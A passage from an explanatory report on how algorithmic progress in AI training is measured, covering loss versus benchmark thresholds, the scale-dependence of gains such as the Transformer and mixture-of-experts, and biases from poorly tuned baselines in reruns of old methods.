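Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues avoided several of these problems in their 2024 study by measuring loss on standard collections of text. Loss changes smoothly with ability, so models do not all bunch near the maximum or at the level of guessing. Researchers can calculate it as easily for an old open model as for a new one, and question formats or a lack of tools do not put the old model at a disadvantage. The text also stays the same over time.

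Contamination remains possible, since a well-known test text may be in the training data. Loss per token is comparable only between models that split text into tokens the same way, and for other models the researcher has to convert it to loss per word or per character. Loss also depends on how closely the training data resembles the test text, so a developer who replaces ordinary web pages with worked solutions to problems may get a far more useful model with no better loss on encyclopedia articles.

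The main drawback of using loss is that it misses most of what post-training adds. A model that has learned to solve hard problems by reasoning at length may predict ordinary text no better than before. Estimates based on loss therefore probably understate catch-up progress as a whole, as Shah notes, while those based on benchmarks probably overstate it. This is one reason for the gap between the estimates of 2.7× and 16× a year, although the two studies also cover different years. Companies with closed models rarely provide the probabilities needed to calculate loss, so a benchmark is often the only option for the most capable models.

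### When the scale itself changes

The threshold method assumes that a score means the same thing at the start and end of the period studied. Artificial Analysis's version history shows that this holds only briefly for its index. Version 3.0, which Scher used, ran from September to December 2025. Version 4.0 followed in January 2026, 4.1 in June, 4.2 and 4.3 in September, and 5.0 in October. By then, the index no longer included any of the ten tests in version 3.0, though it still had newer editions of some of them.

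These revisions lowered scores considerably. The best models scored 73 on version 3.0 and 50 or less on version 4.0, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. Ten models in Scher's sample had already passed 50 on the old scale a month before 50 became the top score on the new one. The change to version 4.2 lowered one small model's score from 23 to 15, and Artificial Analysis (2026) warned that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

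An analyst who mixed versions would therefore raise the threshold without noticing. Newer models would need more ability, and usually more compute, to score the same number of points, so progress would look slower or even appear to go backwards. Using one version throughout would avoid this, but old models often have no score on the new version and new models have none on the old one. In *AA Intelligence Index*, Raschka keeps a separate score for each version and leaves the newest one blank for models without a published result.

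### The forecasts for September 2026

Scher made a prediction that was meant to be testable. Its baseline was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open Chinese model from 29 September 2025 with an estimated training compute of 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and, in Scher's data, a score of 65.9 on the index. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 the least training compute needed by any model to reach 65 would be about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, 20 times less than the baseline, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴. Shah predicted 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 12.7 times less, with an 80% interval from 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴. Shah accepted Scher's data for this forecast but expected the true rate of catch-up to be lower than the forecast implied.

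Neither forecast can be scored as written. Scher specified a score but not a version of the index. Artificial Analysis discontinued version 3.0 three months after DeepSeek's model came out and has stopped reporting three of its ten tests, so later models have no comparable score. Using whichever version is current would make no sense either, because the highest score on the version in use in July 2026 was 60 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so no model had reached 65.

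The starting point is also doubtful. LLMBase's *V3.2 Exp (Reasoning)* lists the model's results on the ten tests of version 3.0, and their plain average is 57.1, not 65.9. Scher may have used the score of a later release with a similar name. This would hardly affect the 16× and 60×, because the thresholds of 60 and 65 have no weight in the mean and little influence on the median, but the forecast would then have started from a model that had not reached 65.

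A looser check is to look for a cheaper model that matched DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on a scale common to both. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, from February 2026, seems to have done so within five months. It scored 37 on version 4.0 of the index, where DeepSeek's model appears to have scored 32.9, according to Design for Online's *DeepSeek V3.2 Exp*. Both models score 144 on Epoch AI's separate capability scale, according to its *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* and *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)*.

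*Alibaba's latest flagship models are open weights MoE performers* notes that Alibaba did not disclose its training data, so the compute is uncertain. The model uses about 3 billion parameters for each token, as did Qwen3-30B-A3B, which took roughly 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train. If Alibaba used the same number of tokens, the new model took about a fifth of the compute of DeepSeek's model. That fraction is inside both forecast intervals but above both central forecasts, with seven months to go. It would fall outside Shah's interval only if Alibaba had used more than about 55 trillion tokens, and outside Scher's only if it had used more than about 105 trillion.

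On that assumption, the compute needed for this level of ability fell about fivefold in five months, which is more than a rate of 3× a year would produce in a full year. However, this compares only one pair of models, and the newer one reasons at great length. The comparison also can't show how the compute needed for 65 points on the old scale changed if DeepSeek's model never reached that score. Even without these problems, the result would have done little to settle the disagreement, because the two central forecasts differ by a factor of only 1.6 and Shah's whole interval lies inside Scher's.

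## Choosing the compute scale and the reference algorithm

Choosing a capability threshold also roughly determines how large the compared training runs will be, because reaching a lower score takes less compute. Some methods save a far larger share of compute in large runs than in small ones, so the measured rate of progress depends on how much compute the models used and on which older method the researcher compares these methods with.

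### Why a single multiplier can fail

Suppose that for both an old and a new method, the part of the loss above its floor E falls as a power of training compute:

old method: L − E = A₁ × C₁^(−a₁)

new method: L − E = A₂ × C₂^(−a₂)

Here C₁ and C₂ are the amounts of compute that the two methods need to reach the same loss. If we set the right-hand sides equal, the compute-equivalent gain C₁/C₂ is proportional to C₁^(1 − a₁/a₂), or equivalently to C₂^(a₂/a₁ − 1). The gain is constant if a₁ and a₂ are equal, and it grows with scale if the new method's exponent, a₂, is larger.

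Gundlach and colleagues measured such a case. They compared the Transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design that reads text one token at a time and was the usual choice for language models before 2017. To reach a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. To reach 4.4, it needed 29 times as much. They put the floor at 1.9, so the parts of the loss above it are 3.4 and 2.5. These two points give

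1/a₁ − 1/a₂ = ln(29/7.9) / ln(3.4/2.5) ≈ 4.2

The Transformer's exponent, a₂, is about 0.093, which makes the LSTM's about 0.067. The gain therefore grows as C₂^0.39, or 2.4-fold for each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute. The exponent is 0.28 if the gain is expressed in terms of the LSTM's compute, so anyone using such a formula has to check which model's compute it refers to.

The Transformer reached a loss of 5.3 with roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP. Extending the line to 10²² FLOP multiplies the gain by about 520, to 4,100×. With the same starting point, the gain at 10²² FLOP would be about 1,600× if the LSTM's exponent were really 0.070, and about 12,000× if it were 0.064. These alternatives are hard to tell apart in the range of the experiments, because at the second measured point they predict gains of 23× and 35× instead of 29×.

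### Small gains in small models

Gundlach's team wanted to explain the 22,000× gain between 2012 and 2023 that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 from published models. They began with ablations, which remove or replace one component of a model to see how much worse it gets. The team used a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and retuned the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, for every variant.

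No single component they replaced had doubled efficiency. Moving the normalisation step earlier in each layer gave a 1.87× gain, and the AdamW optimiser gave 1.67× over plain gradient descent. Rotary encoding, a newer way of encoding each token's position, gave 1.44×, and a newer activation function gave 1.17×. Changing the learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference.

Researchers often multiply the gains from individual components to estimate the total gain. To test this, the team built a "Retro" Transformer with four of the newer components reversed at once. The separate gains from these components multiply to 3.55×, but the modern Transformer was only 1.33× more efficient than the Retro one. For the whole path from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, the product is 21.7× and the measured gain is 7.9×. Nearly all of this gap comes from the same four components, because the gain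 from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer is about 6× whether multiplied or measured.

A likely reason is that a model's components work best with the others in its design. An old component can hurt performance more in a modern model than it did in its original one, so replacing components one at a time exaggerates the value of each. The size of this effect is uncertain. The 1.33× and 7.9× figures come from comparing fitted scaling curves. When the team compared individual training runs instead, the four components together gave 2.7×, much closer to the predicted 3.55×, and the whole path gave 5.9×.

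In other experiments, the combined gain was close to the product of the separate gains. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention, a faster way to run part of the Transformer on a chip. In a model with about 50 million parameters, the combined gain was 3.48× and the product was 3.65×. In a model with about 110 million parameters, the combined gain was 1.80× and the product was 1.92×. Multiplying separate gains therefore tends to overstate the total, by anything from a few per cent to almost threefold in these experiments.

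Published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and mixture-of-experts designs (explained below) bring the total at small scale to under 100×. That leaves a factor of more than 200 to explain.

### Two changes that account for most of the gain

Gundlach's team then varied the scale, training Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 11 million on the same web text. They fitted a power law to each design's results. The LSTM fell further behind as compute grew, as in the worked example. The modern and Retro Transformers improved at nearly the same rate, so the four newer components seem to give a roughly constant gain. The same seems true of the choice of optimiser.

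The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between parameters and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. Hoffmann's team showed in 2022 that models and datasets should grow in equal proportion, a rule usually called Chinchilla scaling. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit of this correction from the two formulas, without running an experiment. The two rules give similar results at the scales Kaplan's team had tested, then diverge as training runs get larger. The gain from switching to Chinchilla scaling stays below 10× for most of the range from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP.

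At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the scale the paper uses for leading models in 2023, the extrapolated gain over the LSTM is 3,360×, somewhat less than the crude line above gives. The switch to the Transformer and the move to Chinchilla scaling account for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale. Together, these two changes contribute about 1,270×, and everything else contributes 2.6×. The Transformer alone contributes roughly 350×.

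By comparison, Ho and colleagues (2024) credited the Transformer with a gain of about 7×, or 20% of the total gain on a log scale. They noted that this could be too low if the Transformer made it easier to use large amounts of compute, which is close to what the later experiments suggest.

The current version of the paper is from November 2026, but people still quote figures from the version a year earlier. The original total for 2023 was 6,930×, with 89% from the same two changes, and the Gundlach team's conference abstract still gives that total. The revision raised the gain at the smallest scale from 6.28× to 7.9× but halved the extrapolated total. The annual rate fell only slightly, from 2.23× to 2.1×, because the total compounds over eleven years. But the part of the 22,000× that the paper leaves unexplained grew from about 3× to 6.5×.

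### The same models measured against different references

If gains depend on scale, a researcher can measure steady algorithmic progress in a period when nobody improves the algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives an example. Suppose developers switched from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then changed only the size of their training runs. If the Transformer's advantage is ten times larger at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale, the usual methods would show a further tenfold gain over those seven years, or 1.4× a year.

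Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example, using a series of modern Transformers that differ only in how much compute went into them. The series' gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but its gain over a dense Transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, doesn't grow. The models in the series are mixture-of-experts models, and Gundlach and colleagues treat their advantage over the dense Transformer as a constant 2×.

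The regression equation given earlier makes the problem easy to see. Let s be the power with which the gain grows in the new method's compute (0.39 in the worked example) and g₀ the yearly growth of log efficiency at a fixed scale. When log compute grows by d a year, the regression returns

g = g₀ + s × d

Gundlach's team put frontier compute growth at 4.2× a year, so d is 1.44 and s × d is 0.56. Even if g₀ were zero, the gain over the LSTM would appear to grow by 75% a year, close to their 63%. If compute growth slowed to 2× a year, the apparent growth would drop to 31%, even though the methods were the same. A regression that assumes the same gain at all scales cannot separate g₀ from s × d.

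Estimates therefore depend on when the sample starts. A sample that begins in 2012 includes the switch to the Transformer and all the benefit it brought as models were scaled up. The recipes that Patel and Han compared begin in 2019, when leading language models were already Transformers, so the switch probably adds nothing to their estimate of 1.57× a year. This makes their low figure easier to reconcile with Gundlach's 2.1×.

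### Doubts about the extrapolation

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho objects that Gundlach's team ran experiments at up to 10¹⁸ FLOP, and below 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, and then drew conclusions about models at up to 10²³. The way a gain depends on scale could change between those sizes. LSTMs might stop improving at some size, which would make the true gain larger than any extrapolated figure, or their curve might run closer to the Transformer's than the small runs suggest. When Gundlach's team varied one assumption by a quarter, their total for 2023 ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The lower figure would leave most of the large gain unexplained.

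The LSTM's settings are another weak point, because few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs. Gundlach's team gave each design the same amount of learning-rate tuning, but they kept the LSTM at one layer and did not search every setting at every size. In their own tests, switching off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. On the fitted LSTM curve, that improvement is equivalent to using about 8× more compute. Another such discovery would reduce the Transformer's advantage. If it helped large LSTMs more than small ones, it would also change the exponent, which would affect the extrapolated total far more.

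However, the models saw only 128 tokens of text at a time, about a paragraph, which probably made the measured gap smaller. Transformers are especially good at using information from much further back in a text.

The experiments also left out improvements in training data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better training data, though he says he has no detailed evidence. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study that introduced a dataset with a claimed 10× gain, but most common web datasets in that study were within 3× of one another. A 10× gain from data would more than close the 6.5× gap between 3,360× and 22,000×, while a 3× gain would leave a little over 2× unexplained.

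Ho also points out that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data might explain that improvement, but scale-dependent methods cannot.

The effects of data can also depend on scale, and they need not favour large models. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, one study found that filtering out poor training text helps at low compute but less as compute grows, until it is better not to filter at all. A gain measured in small runs would then overstate the gain in large ones.

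### Other gains that change with scale

Sanderson and colleagues had already divided improvements into "compute-dependent" ones, which help mainly in large runs, and "compute-independent" ones, which help at any scale. They classify the Transformer as compute-dependent and estimate its gain at 20× to 50×, based on the original translation experiments of 2017. The lower figure comes from comparing a Transformer trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP with an older system trained with 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The first version of Gundlach's paper extrapolated a gain of 91× at the scale of leading models in 2017, so the trend line from the small LSTM runs may be too steep.

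Their own experiments are less convincing. They trained a small copy of GPT-2 at the two sizes mentioned above, with and without each improvement. Each run lasted 50,000 steps, although fully training the larger model would take about 600,000.

| Change | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters | Predicted type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× | Dependent |
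| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× | Dependent |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84× | 1.42× | Independent |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× | Independent |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention | 3.48× | 1.80× | Independent |

Multi-query attention and sparse attention both reduce the work or memory a Transformer needs to relate tokens to one another. They harmed the smaller model but did almost no harm to the larger one, as Sanderson's team had predicted. However, the combined gain from the improvements that were supposed to be independent of scale fell by half in the larger model. This could mean that these improvements mainly help small models, or only that they speed up the early part of training.

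The result for sparse attention is also inconsistent. In the larger model it ended with a clearly lower loss than the baseline, which should have produced a gain above 1× by the team's definition. Two sizes and one short run of each are not enough to classify any of these methods. The table is better evidence that a gain measured at one size may not hold at another.

Researchers have tested mixture-of-experts models much more thoroughly. In these models, many sub-networks ("experts") replace part of each layer, and a router selects a few of them for each token. The model can therefore have very many parameters while using only a small share of them, and so little compute, on each token. Gundlach's team did not train any of these models. They took the constant 2× gain from earlier comparisons and acknowledge that newer designs might gain more at larger scales.

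In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters at the Chinese company Ant Group. They varied the share of experts in use, the size of each expert and the training compute, mostly between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The gain over dense models rose with compute in every design they tested. For a model that uses 3.1% of its experts at a time, their formula predicts a gain of just over 7× at 10²² FLOP, and its coefficients imply that each further tenfold increase in compute raises the gain by about a quarter.

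They checked the prediction by training two models on the same trillion tokens. One was a mixture-of-experts model that used 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters per token, and the other was a dense model with 6.1 billion. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss with less than a seventh of the compute. This supports the predicted gain at one scale, but a single pair of models can't confirm how fast the gain grows with scale.

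Other estimates differ on how much the gain grows with compute. *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski et al., 2024) also found that the advantage over dense models widens with model size and training budget. Forethought reads its results as a gain of 20× at only 10²⁰ FLOP, several times what Tian's formula gives at that scale. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), about a larger model from the same Ant Group programme, gives a gain of about 3× at 10²¹ FLOP and just over 3.5× at 10²⁴, so each tenfold increase in compute raises the gain by only about 5%. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for caution, since it identifies conditions in which adding experts mainly changes the constant in a scaling law and leaves the exponent unchanged.

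Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers divide compute between parameters and data. A commenter on *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a summary that Gundlach's team posted online, points to a study in which using one expert in eight gave a 3× gain and one in 32 gave 6×. To get the full gain, the models needed three and six times as many tokens per active parameter, respectively, as a dense model. A researcher who trains both kinds of model at the ratio that suits the dense one will underestimate the gain. Tian's team also found that, for a given budget, the best mixture-of-experts model is smaller than the best dense model and is trained on more data.

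If the gain does grow, progress measured against a dense Transformer is no longer zero. With compute growing at its historical rate of 4.2× a year, the formula from Tian and colleagues implies progress of about 16% a year, and the figures in *Every FLOP Counts* imply about 3%. Both are far below the 63% for the same kind of models measured against an LSTM.

### Progress at a fixed amount of compute

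The research organisation Forethought used the results from Gundlach's team to estimate how fast algorithms would have improved if training runs had stopped growing. With compute growing as it actually did, the gain over the LSTM from 2017 to 2025 was 21,400×, which corresponds to a halving time of about 7 months, or 3.5× a year. With runs held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain was 155×, which corresponds to a halving time of about 13 months, or 1.9× a year.

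Both totals come from the November 2025 version of the paper. The revision halved the total for 2023. Halving the 21,400× too would lengthen the shorter halving time only from 6.7 to 7.2 months, so the contrast between the two rates probably changes little under the revision. The contrast still depends on the extrapolation from small LSTM runs.

Nearly all of the 155× comes from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer, which had happened by 2018, so the 13-month figure does not measure the current pace for a developer with a fixed budget. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* guesses that all other improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018 add up to less than 10×, or around 30% a year, which is a halving time of more than two and a half years. The guess leaves out better data, changes that allow longer inputs, and training to reason, so it is too low for progress as a whole.

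These comparisons also apply only to pre-training loss. Forethought suspects that reasoning training depends strongly on scale, because reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, and because small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. Nobody has yet published a curve of gain against compute for reasoning training, so the effect on the overall rate of algorithmic progress is unknown. The implications of scale-dependence for AI systems that speed up AI research depend partly on whether those systems could also find new methods that work at a fixed scale.

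### What an estimate has to state

"Algorithms improve 3× a year" has no definite meaning if gains depend on scale. A usable estimate specifies the old and new methods, the level of performance at which it compares them, and the compute each one used. For a yearly rate, it should also state whether compute stayed fixed or grew during the period, and how fast. The main result from Gundlach's team is much narrower when stated with these details. In a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the methods of 2023 use 3,360 times less compute than a one-layer LSTM, a figure extrapolated from LSTM runs of less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. In runs as small as the experiments themselves, the same methods save less than 100×.

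The right compute scale and reference algorithm depend on what the estimate is for. For a developer who already trains modern Transformers, the gain over an LSTM is irrelevant, so a current dense or mixture-of-experts model is the better reference. A forecaster extrapolating the historical trend can use a rate measured as compute grew, but only while compute keeps growing at about the same speed. Researchers who can only do small runs can still report the gain at several sizes, so that readers can see whether it rises, falls or stays flat with scale before applying it to a model a million times larger.

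## Re-running old methods with properly tuned settings

A comparison between an old method and a new one also depends on how well the experimenter trains the old one. Hyperparameters are settings that a developer chooses before training and that stay outside what the model learns. They include the learning rate, the batch size (how much data the model processes before each parameter update), the warmup (an initial period when the learning rate rises) and weight decay (which pulls parameters towards zero). A model with poor settings usually still learns, but needs more compute to reach the same loss.

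People who invent a method try many settings while developing it, but they often train the baseline they compare it with on settings copied from an older paper. The measured gain then includes the benefit of the extra tuning, and authors who report only their best run inflate it further. The error can be large when the gain is expressed as compute, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, point out that a 2% difference in loss can mean a 40% difference in estimated compute.

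Rerunning an old method with today's settings can understate algorithmic progress. Suppose developers in 2017 wasted half their compute on a poor learning rate, and everyone now knows a better one. A rerun with the better rate makes the old method look twice as efficient as it was in practice, which halves the measured gain. This comparison is right for measuring what a new design is worth, but it understates how much less compute developers need than they used to, because learning how to choose settings is itself algorithmic progress. Chinchilla scaling, for instance, is only a better choice of model size and dataset size, and Gundlach and colleagues credit it with a 3.7× gain by 2023.

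### Retraining image classifiers to AlexNet's accuracy

Rerunning old models to measure progress in neural networks largely began with *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Hernandez and Brown retrained public versions of popular image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, until they matched the 79.1% top-5 accuracy of the researchers' own copy of AlexNet. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images for which the correct label is among the model's five best guesses. They calculated the compute used to train each model by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images and by the number of passes through the data (epochs) needed to reach that accuracy.

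AlexNet, from 2012, took 90 epochs. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, took 4 and used about half as many operations per image, so the compute needed fell 44-fold. Some models saved compute in only one of these ways. GoogLeNet, for example, needed 11 times fewer epochs than AlexNet but 2.6 times as many operations per epoch, so the compute needed fell 4.3-fold.

Hernandez and Brown did very little tuning. They tried three starting learning rates and three amounts of decay on one model, found that the values suggested with the public code worked best, and mostly kept the suggested settings for the other models. But they did replace the usual learning rate schedule, which cut the rate tenfold every 30 epochs, with a smooth decline. On the usual schedule, many newer models reached the target at exactly epoch 31, just after the first cut. The smooth decline often raised the measured gain by 2× to 4×,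 with no meaningful effect on final accuracy. GoogLeNet, for example, reached the target after 8 epochs on the smooth schedule, and its gain would have been 1.1× if it had taken until epoch 31.

They smoothed the schedule for every model except AlexNet. EfficientNet's developers also supplied its figure from a run with one epoch of warmup instead of five, because with five the model would still have been warming up at epoch 4. Adjusting only the newer models is less unfair than it sounds, since the target was AlexNet's final accuracy and smoothing mainly speeds up early learning. However, AlexNet had already reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 epochs, and stopping its training there would have reduced the overall gain to 30×, or about 1.6× a year instead of 1.7×.

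Other choices probably made the estimated gain too small. The copy of AlexNet seems to have started from better initial parameter values than the original, so the old method benefited from later knowledge. The newer models were also designed for higher accuracy than the target required. When Hernandez and Brown shrank ResNet-50, a classifier from 2015, to a size that suited AlexNet's accuracy, its efficiency improved 2.1×.

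They also tried a higher target, ResNet-50's 92.9% top-5 accuracy, and found a 10× gain in about four years. They report a halving time of 17 months, close to the 16 months at AlexNet's level, although a 10× gain in exactly four years would imply about 14 months. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* criticises the method as sensitive to the exact benchmark and threshold. The two results do little to answer this criticism because both use the same benchmark and have an EfficientNet as the newest model.

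In machine translation, Hernandez and Brown found a gain of 61× over three years against one older system and 9× over one year against another. They took the compute from published training runs rather than from reruns, so the figures include any difference in how well the original teams tuned their systems.

### What happens to claimed gains after equal tuning

In 2017, several new designs seemed to have overtaken the LSTM in language modelling. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) used the same automated search to tune the settings of the LSTM and two of its rivals. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. On Penn Treebank, a small text dataset, the best published scores were 69.0 for a comparable LSTM, 65.4 for a recurrent highway network and 62.4 for a design found by automated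 search. After tuning, at 24 million parameters each, the LSTM scored 58.3, the highway network 62.2 and the automated design 59.7. Even an LSTM with 10 million parameters scored 59.6.

Tuning helped the highway network much less than the LSTM, probably because the highway network's inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly. Melis and colleagues call such tuning nearly unavoidable when people develop a model, though they can't rule out that their set-up favoured LSTMs. On a second dataset, a one-layer LSTM scored 76.3 with settings tuned for Penn Treebank and 65.9 with settings tuned for that dataset (lower is better).

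But the tuned LSTM included two techniques from 2016, a newer form of dropout and shared embeddings for input and output words. Removing either from the best model raised its perplexity by 5 or 6 points. So although the study shows that the rival designs had no real advantage in 2017, it would be a poor guide to how well people could train an LSTM in 2014. It also held the number of parameters fixed rather than the compute, so its results don't convert directly into a compute-equivalent gain.

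A similar correction applies to Adam, the optimiser that AdamW is based on. An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. Many researchers believed that a simpler optimiser, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), could hardly train Transformers. In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) trained a model with 160 million parameters using each optimiser, tuning both the learning rate and the momentum, which carries part of each update over to the next. With the same number of training tokens, SGD matched Adam at small batch sizes and fell behind as batches grew. SGD did slightly better than Adam on a model with a billion parameters, using batches of about 16,000 tokens.

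Measured in FLOP, Adam's gain can be zero or quite large, depending on the batch size. Developers still have good reason to prefer Adam, because small batches leave most of a large cluster idle. This is another benefit that a FLOP count doesn't measure.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, ran a much larger comparison of eleven optimisers, including AdamW. For each optimiser, at six combinations of model size and amount of data, they changed one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and stopped when no change did. For larger runs, they retuned only the settings whose best values had shifted with scale. They measured an optimiser's gain over AdamW as the number of tokens AdamW would need to reach the same loss, divided by the number the other optimiser used.

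| Optimiser | Claimed gain over AdamW | Remeasured, 0.1–0.5 billion parameters | Remeasured, 1.2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2× | About 1.3× | About 1.1× |
| Soap | 1.4× | About 1.3× | About 1.1× |
| MARS | 2× | Under 1.2× | – |
| Cautious AdamW | 2× | Under 1.2× | – |
| Sophia | 2× | No significant gain | – |

The figure for MARS and Cautious AdamW is an average for optimisers of their type. When remeasured, no optimiser sped up training by more than 1.4×. Many of the original claims came from comparisons with a baseline that used settings from GPT-3. Tuning only that baseline's learning rate made a small model train up to 2× faster, a speedup as large as most of those claimed. Soap was among the few optimisers originally compared with a separately tuned baseline, and its claimed speedup was the closest to the remeasured figure.

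Using identical settings for both methods isn't fair either, because their best settings can differ. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for an optimiser called Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW. Sophia's developers tuned their baseline's learning rate, but their code didn't fully shuffle the training data, which made a lower rate look best. Comparisons partway through training can also mislead, because the ranking of two optimisers can flip as the learning rate falls.

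Qiu and colleagues suspect that poor tuning caused the decline to 1.1× in larger models. They adjusted the learning rate and weight decay to model size using rules derived mainly from theory, and found that Muon, Soap and a third optimiser kept a gain of about 1.4× from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The gain quickly vanished when the adjustment was wrong. Wen and colleagues had extrapolated their settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter models and checked them against a full search only for AdamW, so the new optimisers may have been at a disadvantage at that size.

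A follow-up by Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, again measured a gain of about 10% for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters. A variant that keeps the overall size of each layer's parameters fixed, instead of using weight decay, gained 20–30%. Its best learning rate also changed less with model size, which makes settings from small runs safer to reuse. The claims of 2× were clearly too high for these model sizes, but 1.1× may understate what a well-tuned new optimiser can do.

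### Seven years of recipes and data

Patel and Han's September 2026 experiment applies the rerun approach to whole training recipes. They chose one public recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from OpenWebText (about 9 billion tokens from web pages linked on Reddit) to UltraFineWeb, which is far larger and more carefully filtered. They trained all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and plotted how scores rose with compute between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, using at least three runs per point. Loss is not comparable between models trained on different data, so they measured performance on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks.

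Every run used the same tokenizer, input length and batch size. Patel and Han picked the best split between parameters and data for each combination at each compute budget. They treated the learning rate as the main hyperparameter and searched for its best value at three model sizes and two ratios of data to parameters, then fitted a formula to set it everywhere else. They made an exception for OLMo-2, whose developers had already published the best settings for small models.

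At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a 12.0× gain over the six years (1.51× a year), and better recipes gave 3.7× (1.24× a year). Changing both at once gave about 15× (1.57× a year), about a third of the 44× that the separate gains would give if they multiplied.

Patel and Han think data and recipe improvements barely interact, because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in scores across the 49 combinations. But they trained each combination only once, and effects that add in benchmark scores don't necessarily multiply when converted to compute. The experiment is good evidence that data contributed more than recipes at this scale, but weaker evidence for the exact ratio. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* had argued for the same ranking a year earlier, while noting signs that new designs and optimisers such as Muon were starting to matter more, a change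 that an average over six years could hide.

Patel and Han give several reasons why their total is below the usual 3× a year:

- Some improvements help mainly in larger runs or with longer inputs. Several changes in OLMo-2, for example, are there to keep large training runs stable.
- The experiment gives no credit for better ways of splitting text into tokens or for changes that make a finished model cheaper to run.
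- They do not claim to have found each year's best recipe or dataset, and the results are sensitive to that choice.
- Tests of coding or problem-solving would reward different data. The Pile, a dataset that includes patents, legal opinions and program code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText on OLMES.
- Most of the datasets are selections from the same crawl of the web, so the experiment leaves out synthetic data and material that developers paid experts to write.

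These reasons mostly suggest that 1.57× is too low for the field as a whole, but the gain from better data might shrink at scale. Poor text does less harm to a large model because it has more capacity to spare. Strict filtering also leaves so little text that a large model would have to train on it dozens of times. Many new designs were valuable mainly because they made larger runs possible, a benefit that no comparison at 10¹⁹ FLOP can measure.

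Tuning could bias the 3.7× estimate in either direction. OLMo-2's developers had chosen its settings carefully for this scale, while for the older recipes only the learning rate was searched again, which favours OLMo-2. But that search may have given the older recipes better learning rates than people used at the time, which would remove some real progress from the comparison.

The published range of 1.49× to 1.65× accounts for random variation between runs and its effect on the fitted curves. It doesn't include the effect of untested batch sizes, warmups and other settings, or of choosing a different recipe for a given year. Some intermediate results are also odd. For example, GPT-NeoX scored worse than the older GPT-2 recipe at 10¹⁹ FLOP, although it did better at smaller budgets and had a lower loss on one of the datasets.

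### From a tuning error to an annual rate

If the compute needed to reach a given score halves every year, and poor settings waste half the baseline's compute, then over two years the true gain is 4× and the measured gain is 8×, or 2.8× a year. Over ten years, the true gain is 1,024× and the measured gain is 2,048×, or 2.14× a year. In general, if poor tuning makes the baseline use q times as much compute as it needs, the measured annual gain over n years is too high by a factor of q^(1/n). For q = 2, that factor is 1.41 over two years and 1.07 over ten.

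Covering a longer period doesn't reduce the bias from poorly tuned baselines if the estimate is a product of many published gains. Five successive two-year comparisons, each with a 2× deficit in its baseline, would overstate the ten-year gain 32-fold. The annual rate would be 1.41 times too high, the same as for a single two-year comparison with that deficit.

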